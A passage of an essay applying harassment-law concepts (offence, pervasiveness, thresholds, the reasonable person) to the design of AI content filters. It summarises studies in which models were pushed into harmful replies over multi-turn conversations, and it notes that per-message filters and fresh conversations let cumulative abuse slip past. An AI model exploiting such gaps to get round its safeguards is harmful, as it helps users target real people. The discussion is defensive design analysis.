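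Feinberg borrowed his method of weighing offence from nuisance law, balancing the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on how intense the feeling is, how long it lasts, how widely people would share it and how easily they could avoid the conduct. He discounted reactions that come from unusual sensitivity, and he held that people who fully consent to something cannot complain that it wrongs them. Reasonableness depends on how important the conduct is to the person doing it, how valuable it is to society, whether that person could do it at another time or place, and whether the motive is spite. He counted free expression of opinion as always valuable to society.

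Several of these factors have close relatives in harassment law.

| Feinberg's factor | Nearest counterpart in harassment law | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Severity, and whether the conduct threatens or humiliates | Feinberg grades the feeling, while courts look mainly at the conduct |
| Duration | Frequency | One shocking sight can upset someone for months, but it is still one act |
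| Extent, with a discount for unusual sensitivity | The reasonable person | Feinberg takes common reactions as he finds them, while a court can call a common reaction unreasonable |
| Ease of avoidance | No listed factor | An employee does not have to resign to escape harassment |
| Consent | Whether the conduct was unwelcome | Vinson could go along with sex and still not welcome it |
| Value of the conduct, alternatives and spite | No listed factor | A court need not ask what a sexist joke was worth |
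| None | Interference with work | Feinberg's factors apply to any setting, including a bus |

The *Harris* factors omit the value of the speech, and this omission matters most for AI. Telling a colleague that she is a "dumb ass woman" has little value for a court to weigh, but a novelist may have good reasons to have a character say the same line. A developer would have to add a way to count those reasons, and Feinberg's list is a reasonable place to start.

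Offence alone is a poor thing to measure. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, object that Feinberg treats dislike itself as a reason for prohibition, so his balancing test could justify a ban on begging if beggars irritated enough people strongly enough. In their example, a stranger who simply hates a man's luminous orange tie has no complaint, but a guest at an Irish society's St Patrick's Day ball might, because orange can be an insult there. They argue that insults are wrong because human dignity gives people a claim not to be deliberately demeaned. American courts, however, sometimes accept mere dislike as a ground for law. *Harm and Offense Today* (2024) cites a decision that upheld a ban on women baring their breasts in public as a way of "protecting public sensibilities".

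Simpson has a different worry, that legal protection from offence may teach people to take offence more often. He offers this as a conjecture that would be hard to test. But a developer who set a threshold by counting user complaints would run the same risk, since users who found that complaints worked might well complain more.

### Equal standing, dignity and autonomy

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979) that harassment is sex discrimination, rather than a private injury or a breach of manners, because it exploits and reinforces women's inferior position at work. The Supreme Court agreed in *Meritor* that harassment can be discrimination, but the law professor Katherine Franke complained in *What's Wrong with Sexual Harassment?* (1997) that the Court had never properly explained why. Some feminist scholars had argued that harassment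 is discrimination because the harasser treats women differently from men, others because sexual conduct at work is itself sexist, and others, like MacKinnon, because harassment subordinates women to men.

Which conduct counts as harassment depends on why harassment is wrong. A supervisor's remark that women cannot handle numbers doesn't count if the wrong lies in sexual content, but it is a central case if the wrong lies in subordination. Schultz (2018) takes the subordination view in *Reconceptualizing Sexual Harassment, Again*, arguing that harassment has always been more about sexism than about sex.

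Elizabeth Anderson's 2006 review essay on theories of sexual harassment also covers accounts based on dignity and autonomy. On a dignity account, the harasser wrongs the victim by treating her with contempt. On an autonomy account, he wrongs her by interfering with her choices, above all her choices about sex. Neither account requires him to single out a group. If Hardy had abused men just as badly, a dignity theorist would say he had wronged them too. In 1990 the political scientist Ellen Frankel Paul proposed moving the law in this direction. According to Law & Liberty's *Beware the Backlash*, she wanted to treat severe sexual harassment as a tort, a private wrong for which one person can sue another, rather than as a civil rights violation.

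Title VII fits the equality account better, because it covers only mistreatment based on certain traits and because the U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on workplace equality in *Harris*. Loss of equal standing is a good measure for an anti-discrimination statute but too narrow for a chatbot. A user who wants help tormenting a former partner about his stammer and his dead mother may not be attacking any group, and a model that graded only loss of equal standing would miss most of what is wrong with the request. The model would also need to measure contempt for the individual.

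### A slur the target never hears

Mark Mason, a black dispatcher for a university's campus police, sued over harassment by his supervisor. Another dispatcher was ready to testify that coworkers had used racial slurs when neither Mason nor the supervisor was there. The trial judge kept that testimony from the jury, and Mason lost. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit upheld the result in *Mason v. Southern Illinois University at Carbondale* (2000), partly because Mason had complained about his supervisor and not his coworkers. The court also said that derogatory behaviour a plaintiff never learns of is not harassment of that plaintiff, however severe it is.

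Someone who measures offence must reach the same conclusion about Mason, because people cannot be offended without feeling offended. Simpson points out that they can, however, be harmed without knowing it. The dispatcher who heard the slurs could have taken offence on her own account, and so could Mason if he found out later. Feinberg thought that liberals could not punish private, harmless conduct merely because knowing about it outrages others. For example, a man who is outraged that strangers burn flags in private has not himself been wronged. That reasoning works less well for Mason, whose outrage would be personal if the slurs were about him.

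Whether the slurs harmed Mason depends on whether anyone acted on the contempt they expressed. If a coworker who despised him had quietly advised against promoting him, his career would have suffered even if he never learned why. If nobody did anything like that, it is hard to see how he was set back.

His standing could fall either way. According to Mason's lawyer, the other dispatcher would have testified that coworkers used slurs far more often after the supervisor had used one. This testimony is nearly central on an equality account, because it suggests that the coworkers were learning from their boss that they could look down on black colleagues. A supporter of that account could still accept the court's decision as a limit on who may sue, but not as a finding that nothing wrong had happened.

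The same problem arises when a user asks a chatbot for a racist song about a colleague, to share with friends who will keep it from him. If the friends all enjoy the song, it offends nobody, and it may never affect the colleague. A model that graded offence would give the song a very low score.

### Slights that drive someone out

Suppose the supervisor now tells the only woman on his team every day, always mildly and sometimes with a smile, that women cannot handle figures. After a year she quits. Each remark offends her only a little, and later ones may offend her less as she gets used to them. By the end she may feel more tired than offended.

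Feinberg had a partial answer. He would not let the state punish someone for a single public obscenity, even one meant to offend, but he would let it prohibit a constant bombardment that amounted to harassment. Small offences can therefore add up to a great deal of annoyance, but annoyance is not the main harm this woman has suffered.

An employee driven out of her job by her supervisor's remarks has plainly suffered a setback to her interests. But three months into the remarks, before she left, there may have been little harm to record, and there may be little afterwards if she finds a better-paid job within a week. A harm account also needs to distinguish her supervisor from one who drives an employee out by never saying good morning. Feinberg's definition of harm requires the setback to violate a right, so one must first decide, on grounds other than the size of the setback, whether employees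 have a right not to suffer the slights in question.

Equal standing supplies a plausible one. The supervisor's remarks present women as unfit for the work in the third month as well as the twelfth. Dismissing such treatment can make it worse. Mann (2012), in *Creepers, Flirts, Heroes and Allies*, argues that when others dismiss subtle harassment as innocent flirtation, they undermine women's authority as judges of what is happening to them. The same could happen to a woman whose colleagues tell her that the supervisor was only joking.

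The equality account has trouble justifying a threshold, because even one demeaning remark slightly lowers its target's standing. The law tolerates that remark for other reasons, namely the cost of lawsuits, the value of free speech and the courts' unwillingness to enforce good manners. So an AI developer who knew exactly which harm to measure would still have to decide how much of it to allow.

### The sorites argument

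Any threshold seems to require a point at which one more remark turns acceptable conduct into abuse. The sorites, an ancient Greek puzzle named after the word for a heap, suggests that no such point exists. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet someone who keeps going will end up with a single grain. The argument applies to the supervisor's remark over a year of 250 working days as follows.

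1. If he makes the remark once in the year, the workplace is not abusive.
2. One more remark never makes the difference. If *n* remarks do not make the workplace abusive, then *n* + 1 remarks do not either.
3. By steps 1 and 2, two remarks do not make it abusive. By step 2 again, neither do three, or four, and so on.
4. Therefore 250 remarks, one every working day, do not make it abusive.

The conclusion must be false if the word "pervasive" is to have any use. The reasoning is valid, since step 3 only applies step 2 repeatedly, and step 1 is hard to deny. In ordinary logic, then, step 2 must be false, which means that some number of remarks is acceptable but one more is not. Most people find this hard to believe. If someone proposed 37 as the number, nobody would know how to argue for it over 36.

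Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think there is an exact number but nobody can know it. Others think "the workplace is abusive" can be partly true. If its truth rises evenly from 0 at one remark to 1 at 250 remarks, each use of step 2 introduces an error of only 1/249, or about 0.4%, which would explain why step 2 looks so convincing. But the argument uses it 249 times, and the errors add up to 1.

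The argument also works backwards. If 250 remarks are abusive, and taking one away never makes the difference, then a single remark is abusive. A lenient employer could use the first version to excuse any number of remarks, and a strict one could use the second to punish even one, so neither version is a good reason to abandon thresholds. Both versions could also be applied to tall people or large debts. Someone still has to decide what to do about the supervisor whose number of remarks falls in between.

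### Drawing a line anyway

One solution is to set a number. A legislature could declare that ten such remarks in a year are abusive and nine are not, just as it sets a speed limit without believing that 50 miles an hour is safe and 51 is not. The exact number is arbitrary, but there can be good reasons to draw a line somewhere near it. In *Freedom of Speech and Appellate Review in Workplace Harassment Cases*, the law professor Eugene Volokh shows why a clear line is attractive. He imagines an employer asking a lawyer whether the law requires an employee to take down a calendar that a colleague finds offensive. When the lawyer compares the facts with the legal test, Volokh writes, "you don't get much of an answer". The safe advice is to have the calendar taken down, whether or not the law requires it. *Workplace Harassment* (Burke, 2004) proposes a bright-line test that would be consistent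 with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

A supervisor who knows that the limit is ten remarks can stop at nine. Counting also treats a muttered aside and a speech to the whole office as one remark each. Scoring remarks for severity would replace this problem with another, because severity has borderline cases too.

A legislature can instead leave the borderline cases to judgement. Feinberg saw "no substitute for judgment" when an offence is moderately serious and the conduct only moderately unreasonable. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, accepts that where the law is indeterminate, judges cannot decide a case simply by giving effect to what the law requires, and cannot always treat like cases alike. They must decide anyway, because resolving disputes is a separate and important part of their job.

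This is a good defence of the judge, who has to decide the case, but it is less comforting to an employee whose claim fails when another judge would have allowed it. It also means that two judges who disagree about a borderline case may both have applied the test correctly. Disagreement counts against a standard mainly when judges also disagree about cases that ought to be clear.

Finally, the response can increase gradually. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supervisor pays nothing for nine remarks and $50,000 for ten. If he instead pays $1,000 for each remark after the third, the tenth adds only $1,000, and a mistake about it matters much less. Employers already do something similar when they start with an informal talk and move on to a written warning or dismissal. Colleagues can also respond gradually. Jennifer Saul, in *Stop Thinking (So Much) About 'Sexual Harassment'* (2014),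 argues that philosophers have spent too much effort on defining the term and too little on the responsibilities of bystanders. Someone who hears the third remark can tell the supervisor to stop without first deciding whether he has broken the law.

AI policies can also grade their responses, but adding a few levels does not remove the vagueness. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label replaces one vague boundary between safe and unsafe content with two. This helps only if a mistake at either new boundary does less harm than a mistake at the old one. Some decisions must also be yes or no. A court may adjust the damages, but it must first decide whether the employer is liable.

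## Pervasiveness: adding up conduct over time

Multiplying severity by frequency is easy once someone has decided which acts to count. Harassment can last for years, come from several people and take different forms, and whether an employee wins may depend on how much of it the court counts together. A developer who wanted a model to recognise pervasive abuse would similarly have to decide which messages to count together.

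### One wrong made of many acts

Under Title VII, employees have only 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 days in states that have their own agency for such complaints. This works well enough for a firing, which happens on a particular day, but a workplace can become hostile gradually, with no single day from which to count the deadline.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002). Amtrak, the national passenger railway, hired Abner Morgan, a black man, in 1990 and fired him in March 1995. He said managers had told racial jokes, used racial epithets and disciplined him more harshly than his colleagues. Because he filed his charge in February 1995, the trial judge ruled that Amtrak could not be liable for anything before May 1994.

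The Supreme Court treated each firing or refused promotion as a separate wrong with its own deadline, so Morgan could no longer sue over the older ones. But it said that a hostile environment comes from the "cumulative effect of individual acts", each of which may be lawful on its own. The Court held, by five votes to four, that these acts form a single unlawful practice, and that a court may consider them all if any one falls within the time limit. Justice Clarence Thomas gave the example of an employee who is harassed on days 1 to 100 and then once more on day 401. If the last act is part of the same hostile environment, the employee can still sue over the first hundred days.

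O'Connor, who had written the Court's opinion in *Harris*, dissented. She agreed that a hostile environment was a single claim, but she thought it also occurred each day, so an employee should not be able to sue over days that were too long ago. Otherwise, she argued, someone could put up with harassment for ten years and sue in the eleventh, when witnesses had disappeared and memories had faded. The majority left it to judges to protect employers when an employee's unreasonable delay had harmed their defence. O'Connor's rule would have been simpler to apply, but it would have favoured harassers who spread their conduct over a long time. A supervisor who insulted an employee once a month would have had to answer for only about ten insults, even after ten years.

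### Slicing and dicing

A judge can consider every incident individually and still fail to consider their combined effect. In the Sixth Circuit's *Marilyn H. Williams v. General Motors Corporation* (1999), a woman who worked the midnight shift in a factory storeroom listed 15 complaints. Her supervisor made sexual remarks and put his arm around her neck. A coworker called her a slut. On another night, the same coworker said he was sick of "these fucking women" and threw boxes, one of which grazed her hip. Someone glued a box of forms to her desk, and another coworker padlocked the entrance while she was inside.

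The trial judge sorted the complaints into foul language, annoying treatment by coworkers, unequal treatment and sexual remarks. He found that none of these groups amounted to a hostile environment and ended the case before trial. The Sixth Circuit reversed, saying that he had "robbed the incidents of their cumulative effect".

Scholars call this mistake "slicing and dicing". Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, traces the phrase to the law professor Michael Zimmer, who applied it to judges who weigh each item of evidence in isolation. In *Misjudging a Reasonable Jury*, Tippett and Williams (2026) describe another version, in which judges assign evidence to a different element of the claim, or to a different claim, and then leave it out when deciding whether the environment was hostile. They found that lay people weigh the facts more holistically. Appeals courts have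 repeatedly warned against the practice. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Seventh Circuit told a trial court in *Hall v. City of Chicago* (2013) that it must not "carve up the incidents of harassment" and assess each one separately.

Judging incidents separately is a mistake partly because small harms add up, and partly because it hides what the incidents mean. Gluing a box to a desk could be an ordinary prank, but it looks different in a storeroom where a man says he is sick of women. To use invented figures, suppose a judge starts with a 10% chance that hostility to women explains the coworkers' behavior, and that each of five incidents is twice as likely if that explanation is true. Any one incident raises the chance to only about 18%, but all five together raise it to about 78% if they are independent. A judge who returns to 10% before considering each incident can dismiss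 all five. Adding incidents together also requires care, because five pranks that all followed from one quarrel about a shift would be much weaker evidence of hostility to women.

### Which acts belong together

In *Morgan*, the Court gave lower courts little guidance on when acts form a single practice. It noted that the incidents Morgan described were of the same type, fairly frequent and committed by the same managers. It said a later act would not count as part of the same practice if it had no relation to the earlier ones, or if something such as the employer's intervention had separated them.

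Donna McGullam lost her case in the Second Circuit's *McGullam v. Cedar Graphics, Inc.* (2010). She said that men in a printing company's production department had made lewd remarks about her body and sex life, and that one had talked of putting a bullet in her head. In September 1999 the company moved her, at her request, to a department on the other side of the building. It fired her a year later, and she filed so late that only her last seven days at work fell within the time limit. The only substantial incident that might have happened in those days was a salesman's remark, overheard through a cubicle wall, that a woman he was seeing "wasn't worth the trip" unless he could stay the night. The court held that the remark was not closely enough related to the earlier harassment.

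The trial judge had asked whether the salesman's remark was severe or pervasive by itself. The Second Circuit rejected that test because it would have used the time limit to make courts judge incidents separately again, but it declined to replace the test with a list of factors. Judge Guido Calabresi agreed with the result in *McGullam v. Cedar Graphics, Inc.* but wrote separately to say that he thought courts were in practice considering whether the acts happened in the same environment, how similar they were and how far apart in time. He would add the severity of the earlier acts, because someone who has already endured threats may reasonably hear a later, milder remark as more of the same. Calabresi thought a jury could have found the production department hostile, so McGullam may have lost a good claim because of the transfer she had requested to escape it.

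He also thought that acts too old or too remote to count could still help a court interpret newer ones. The EEOC, which calls breaking up harassment claims "fragmentation," has likewise advised considering older incidents at least as background, according to LexBlog's *What is fragmentation of harassment claims* (2021).

When several people harass one employee, courts add their conduct together. The Sixth Circuit said in Marilyn Williams's case that judges should distinguish supervisors from coworkers only when they decide whether the employer is responsible. This is sensible because the employee has to work in one environment, whoever made it hostile.

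Harassment of other people counts only if the employee knows about it. In the Sixth Circuit's *Dion Berryman v. Supervalu Holdings, Inc* (2012), eleven black warehouse workers sued over racist graffiti, remarks and pranks spread across 25 years. Someone had hung an effigy of a black supervisor in the warehouse. The court refused to pool the incidents and considered for each worker only those he had experienced, seen or heard about. The dissenting judge found it hard to believe that colleagues who sued together did not know about one another's troubles. The majority's principle matches the decision about the slurs that Mark Mason never heard, but in practice, which incidents counted for each man depended on what he remembered to mention when lawyers questioned him.

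The law is less clear on whether courts may add up harassment on different grounds. A black woman might face racial and sexual insults, with neither set bad enough alone to meet the test. A federal trial court in New York called this an open question in its circuit, though it accepted that different forms of harassment can make each other worse, according to Pospis Law's *Court Discusses “Aggregation” Approach to Hostile Work Environment* (2018). Tippett and Williams want courts to treat such cases as a single claim. AI classifiers that score each category separately have the same problem when content falls below the threshold in every category.

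### A count inside a standard

In England and Wales, the UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment of another person, and a course of conduct against one person must involve at least two occasions. The Act covers people who know, or ought to know, that their conduct amounts to harassment. They ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. The Act defines harassment itself only loosely, as including alarm and distress. It is separate from the Equality Act and applies to neighbours and former partners as well as employers.

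Judges have found harassment in cases that barely met this minimum. In *Alexander Baron v Crown Prosecution Service* (2000), two letters were enough in the circumstances. In *Kevin Malcolm Pratt v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2001), so were two separate incidents of violence in a couple's home.

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires at least two acts for a course of conduct, but this rule settles only the cases with a single act. A supervisor who rapes an employee once has met the American threshold for a hostile environment but has not pursued a course of conduct under the 1997 Act, and prosecutors would instead charge him with rape, a more serious crime. If someone has sent two rude letters, a court must still judge whether they amount to harassment. A developer could copy this structure by promising never to suspend an account over a single mildly abusive conversation,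 and using judgement from the second one onward.

### Filters that score one message at a time

A filter that scores each message separately slices and dices automatically. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the resulting failure precisely. Let *g* be the risk score of a single turn, meaning one user message and the reply to it, and let *τ* be the limit for a turn. Let *G* be a score that also takes earlier turns into account, with its own limit *θ*. The filter fails when a conversation as a whole breaks the policy and

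highest *g* < *τ*, but highest *G* ≥ *θ*.

The developer could lower *τ* until the filter caught such conversations, but it would then block equally mild messages from everyone else.

In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested three models on 132 harmful aims, presenting each aim first in a single message and then over a conversation with a simulated user. They calculated a harm score for each condition to measure how much difference the conversation made.

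| Model | Harm score, one message | Harm score, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

GPT-5-mini would have had a perfect result on a test with single messages. Models have more chances to go wrong in a conversation because they give more replies, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If Llama had four independent chances to fail at its single-message rate, it would fail about 34% of the time, far less than 86%. However, the aims in this study were mostly more serious than insults, and the users were not real people.

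Models can also become less safe as a conversation goes on. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful prompts, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and Llama Guard labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and prompt. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. The simulated user's messages generally became safer later in the conversation while the replies became worse, so a filter that checked only the user's messages could have wrongly suggested that the conversation was becoming safer.

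Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that two prompts and one automatic judge are a narrow basis for general conclusions. Their result also differs from the failure that Mishra and colleagues define. Llama Guard labelled the late replies unsafe individually, so a filter on individual replies might have stopped many of them. Adding up replies is necessary only when each one looks acceptable. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that this can happen in conversations with distressed users, where slightly inappropriate guidance does harm over a long period.

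To test detectors for such conversations, Mishra and colleagues built 1,200 artificial conversations, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones on the same topics. All had eight turns, so a detector could not use length to tell them apart. In an older dataset, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had only one, so a program that just counted messages would have scored perfectly.

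They measured success by the chance that a detector scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. Their detector tracks changes of topic, the build-up of sensitive information and the model's increasing compliance. A weighted average of these signals reached only about 0.60, while a small neural network trained on the artificial conversations reached 0.919 on 972 human-written ones. Qwen3Guard, which read each of those 972 conversations in full, reached 0.997 without special training, and a small version of Llama Guard reached 0.695. At least one existing classifier can therefore recognise a harmful pattern very well if the developer gives it the whole conversation.

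### A running total

A simple way to add up messages is to keep a running total of their scores in which older messages count less. Suppose a classifier scores each message from 0 to 100 and blocks any message that scores 50 or more. After each message, the system multiplies the old total by 0.8 and adds the new score. It flags the conversation when the total reaches 100.

A man asks a chatbot to write ten messages to his former wife. They begin as complaints and become more contemptuous, with these invented scores:

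| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 10 | 23 | 38 | 51 | 66 | 77 | 92 | 104 | 118 | 129 |

No message comes close to 50, but the total passes 100 at the eighth.

Because scores fade, the total for messages that all have the same score can never exceed five times that score. Usefully, this means messages that score 20 or less never trigger a flag, however many there are. The earlier formula of severity times frequency had no such minimum. With fading, the boss who fails to say good morning, at 0.5 a day, would never exceed 2.5.

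But the same ceiling protects the supervisor who says every week that women cannot handle figures. If each remark had a severity of 4, his total would never exceed 20, although his conduct is a standard example of pervasive harassment. If the developer multiplied by 0.98 instead of 0.8, his total would reach 100 at the 35th remark. But past messages would also count against all users for much longer, with each message keeping about half its weight 34 messages later.

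Suppose a novelist writing about a cruel marriage asks for ten passages in which the husband torments his wife, and the classifier gives them the same ten scores. The system flags her at the eighth passage, although no real woman will receive any of the passages. The developer could halve the scores for fiction, which would keep her total below 65, but the man who wants to torment his former wife could lower his total by just as much by saying he is writing a novel.

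A model that read the whole conversation could look for differences that the total leaves out. The novelist's passages probably include narration and the wife's replies, while the man may mention a real name or ask which message would hurt most. The model would still make mistakes, and even a low error rate can affect many innocent people when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are abusive, and the model flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 abusive conversations and 4,995 innocent ones.

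A flag should therefore usually lead to something milder than a refusal. Mishra and colleagues suggest warnings, added friction or a stricter policy for the rest of the conversation. Guo and colleagues trained a monitor that can ask about the user's purpose or steer the reply before it resorts to refusing. Half of its training reward depended on intervening sparingly, and a single intervention in a harmless four-turn conversation cut that component from 1 to 0.225. The novelist might then have to answer a question about her book, which would be a nuisance but much better than losing the chapter.

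### How much to remember

The running total works only if the ten messages are in one conversation. If the man starts a new conversation for each, every total begins at zero and none goes above 35.

Within a conversation, a developer needs to store little new data, because the earlier messages are usually already in the model's input and the running total is a single number. Checking the full transcript at every turn takes more computation but intrudes little on privacy, because users expect a chatbot to consider what they said a minute ago.

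To add up one user's conversations, the developer has to link them to an account and keep some record of each one after it ends, perhaps even after the user has deleted it. Keeping only scores and dates would reveal less than keeping the text, but a reviewer can't tell from a score of 30 whether a message concerned the same former wife, a different person or a character in a novel. Without that information, the reviewer could not decide whether the messages belong together, and the user could not effectively dispute a flag. Keeping the text solves this problem but creates a file that may include the user's illnesses, sex life and family quarrels. The record may also combine conversations from several people who share an account. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the text only of conversations that cross a fairly high limit, and to delete it after a fixed period unless another such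 conversation follows.

Some patterns appear only across many users. Suppose forty people each ask a chatbot for one insulting message to the same woman. She receives forty insults, though no account has a history of abuse. An American court would add up the conduct of forty coworkers. Under the UK's 1997 Act, an act also counts as the conduct of anyone who aided or procured it, so a ringleader who got two friends to send one message each would have acted on two occasions. To detect the pattern, an AI developer would have to compare the targets of requests across accounts. That requires an index of the people its users write about, many of whom would never have used the service or agreed to its terms. The index could confuse two women with the same name, and it would raise a false alarm whenever thousands of people wanted jokes about the same politician. Such an index isn't justified for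 ordinary insults, especially since the email or social media service that delivers the messages already has all forty in her inbox.

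## The reasonable person: whose view decides

Once a court has decided which incidents to count together, it must decide whose view of them matters. The man responsible may think he was joking, the woman he targeted may think he was abusing her, and their colleagues may be divided. For the objective half of the test, the court uses the view of an imagined observer, the reasonable person.

The reasonable person standard protects employers from claims by unusually sensitive employees, such as the one who felt persecuted by loudly closed doors. It also protects employees by not letting the harasser's own view of his conduct decide the case. Charles Hardy may have believed he was only joking, but a court asks how his remarks would strike a reasonable person, so someone can create a hostile environment without meaning to.

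Both protections would be useful in an AI content policy. People who ask a chatbot for a cruel joke about a colleague may well call it harmless, and a model that relied on their judgment would write almost anything. If the standard were instead the reaction of the most easily hurt reader, the model would refuse to write even a gentle retirement speech.

### Rabidue, Ellison and the reasonable woman

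The phrase "reasonable person" does not specify what the observer is like. That omission mattered in *Rabidue v. Osceola Refining Co.*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 1986. Vivienne Rabidue worked at an oil company in Michigan, where a supervisor, Douglas Henry, routinely used obscene words for women, sometimes about her. Other men displayed pictures of naked or half-dressed women. One poster, up for eight years, showed a man with a golf club standing over a woman with a golf ball on her breasts.

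The court ruled for the employer by two votes to one. It asked how the conduct would affect a reasonable person in similar circumstances, including how vulgar the workplace had been before Rabidue arrived and what she could have expected when she took the job. The majority also thought the posters had very little effect in a society that openly sold erotica at newsstands and showed it on television. On this reasoning, the cruder a workplace already is, the harder it is for a newcomer to object.

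Judge Damon Keith, dissenting, wanted the court to take the view of a reasonable woman, because otherwise the men who gave offence would also set the standard for what was offensive. The best defence of the majority is that people in different jobs talk differently, and judges should not hold a refinery to the manners of a law office. That is a good reason to consider context, but it does not explain why a long habit of demeaning women should count in the employer's favour.

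The Ninth Circuit adopted a view like Keith's in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991). Kerry Ellison and Sterling Gray worked in the same office of the Internal Revenue Service. After they had lunch once, Gray began to hang around Ellison's desk and ask her out. When she put him off, he handed her a note saying he had cried over her. This frightened her, and she asked a male colleague to tell Gray she was not interested. While she was away on a training course, Gray mailed her a three-page letter about watching her from afar. The trial judge called his conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial" and ended the case.

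The Ninth Circuit reversed, again by two votes to one. It accepted that Gray might have seen himself as a harmless suitor. But it reasoned that women are much more likely than men to be victims of rape and sexual assault, so a woman may reasonably worry that such attention will end in violence where a man would see no danger. It held that a supposedly sex-blind reasonable person standard tends to reflect a man's view in practice. Courts should therefore take the view of a reasonable person of the victim's sex, here a reasonable woman.

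Judge Albert Stephens, who dissented, preferred one standard for both sexes and thought that men could understand how conduct affects women if they knew the circumstances. Others object that women do not all think alike. *The Generative Reasonable Person* cites the philosopher Susan Dimock, who argues that even the "reasonable woman" is too general. A woman who has spent twenty years on building sites may read Gray's letter differently from a student on her first placement. The "reasonable woman" standard may also suggest that women are fragile, which an employer could use as an excuse to keep them out of rough jobs.

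Judging harassment from the victim's perspective does not always help the victim. In Patricia Brooks's case, the Ninth Circuit asked how a reasonable woman in her position would see her coworker's assault, and still ruled against her.

### A reasonable person in the plaintiff's position

The Supreme Court has never expressly chosen between *Rabidue* and *Ellison*. In *Harris* it referred simply to a reasonable person, and in *Oncale* it told courts to take the view of a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position, considering all the circumstances. This wording keeps one standard for everyone and treats differences between people as part of the facts. A court can ask how the love letter in *Ellison* would strike someone who had already turned the writer down and sat 20 feet from him, without deciding how women in general feel about love letters. Many men in that position would also find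 the letter frightening.

The wording leaves open which facts about the plaintiff count as part of her "position". Her rank and what colleagues have already done to her clearly count. Suppose she survived an assault years ago and panics when a man stands behind her chair. If the observer shares that history, the observer would panic too, and the test would no longer guard against unusual sensitivity. If the observer shares nothing with her, the court is back to the reasoning in *Rabidue*, with its comparison to newsstands. A sensible compromise would include the facts that her colleagues knew or should have expected. A man who happens to stop behind her chair would then have done nothing wrong, but one who knows about the assault and stands there every morning might have.

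Someone might now ask a chatbot to write a letter like Gray's. A man could mention in passing that a colleague has stopped replying to him and ask a model to make his letter to her sound warmer. Her view is the one that matters, but the model has only his account. An instruction to consider a reasonable person in her position would direct the model's attention to her silence, but it could not supply facts he leaves out, such as that she has already asked a friend to make him stop.

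### Average, ideal or a mixture

*Rabidue* also raises the question of whether a reasonable person behaves as people usually do or as they should. A standard based on usual behavior would make harassment lawful wherever it is common, while one based on ideal behavior would require courts to enforce perfect manners, which the Supreme Court has refused to do.

In 2018, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia proposed that ordinary people mix the average and the ideal when they judge what is reasonable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) reports that he surveyed more than 200 people about quantities in 13 legal scenarios, such as how many weeks late a building project might be. As he had predicted, the amounts they judged reasonable fell between the average and the ideal.

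One can write this idea as

reasonable = *w* × ideal + (1 − *w*) × average,

where *w* is the weight that people give to the ideal. Suppose that the average office hears six demeaning jokes a month, the ideal is none, and *w* is one half. The reasonable number is then three. If such jokes become twice as common everywhere, the reasonable number rises to six, although the jokes are just as demeaning as before. (Tobia did not study jokes, and the figures are invented.) A mixture is stricter than the average, but it still becomes more lenient as behaviour gets worse.

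*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) tested how lay people judge negligence. Many economists and lawyers think that a reasonable person takes a precaution whenever it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. In one of Jaeger's four experiments, 111 Americans judged companies that had skipped a precaution. When they learned that 90% of others would have taken it, they found the company negligent 77% of the time, compared with 59% when only 10% would have. The cost made no detectable difference, even though the expected loss was nine times the cost in some cases and a ninth of the cost in others.

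Jaeger then varied the share of others who would have taken the precaution from 0% to 90%, to find out whether people had an average or an ideal in mind. Ratings should have jumped at around 50% if people compared the company with the average, and much earlier if they compared it with the most careful companies. Instead, the ratings rose fairly steadily from 10.9 to 15.8 on a 21-point scale, and 45 of the 60 participants fitted neither pattern. A further experiment with 53 people gave mixed evidence that slightly favoured the average.

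Jurors may well rely on custom in harassment cases as they do in negligence cases. If a jury hears that everyone at the refinery talked like Henry, it may be less inclined to find his talk abusive. But custom is not always decisive. In Jaeger's first experiment, 42% of participants found a company negligent even though it had followed custom and the precaution it skipped was not worth the cost.

### Testing models on lay judgement

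A developer who adopted the reasonable person as a standard would in practice be asking a model to simulate that person. This can work only if the model can roughly predict how ordinary people judge. *The Generative Reasonable Person*, by Yonathan Arbel, tested this ability in three replications. Arbel collected each answer in a new session so that a model's earlier answers could not affect later ones. In many sessions the model answered as an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat. In the first two studies, Arbel mainly checked whether changing a fact moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

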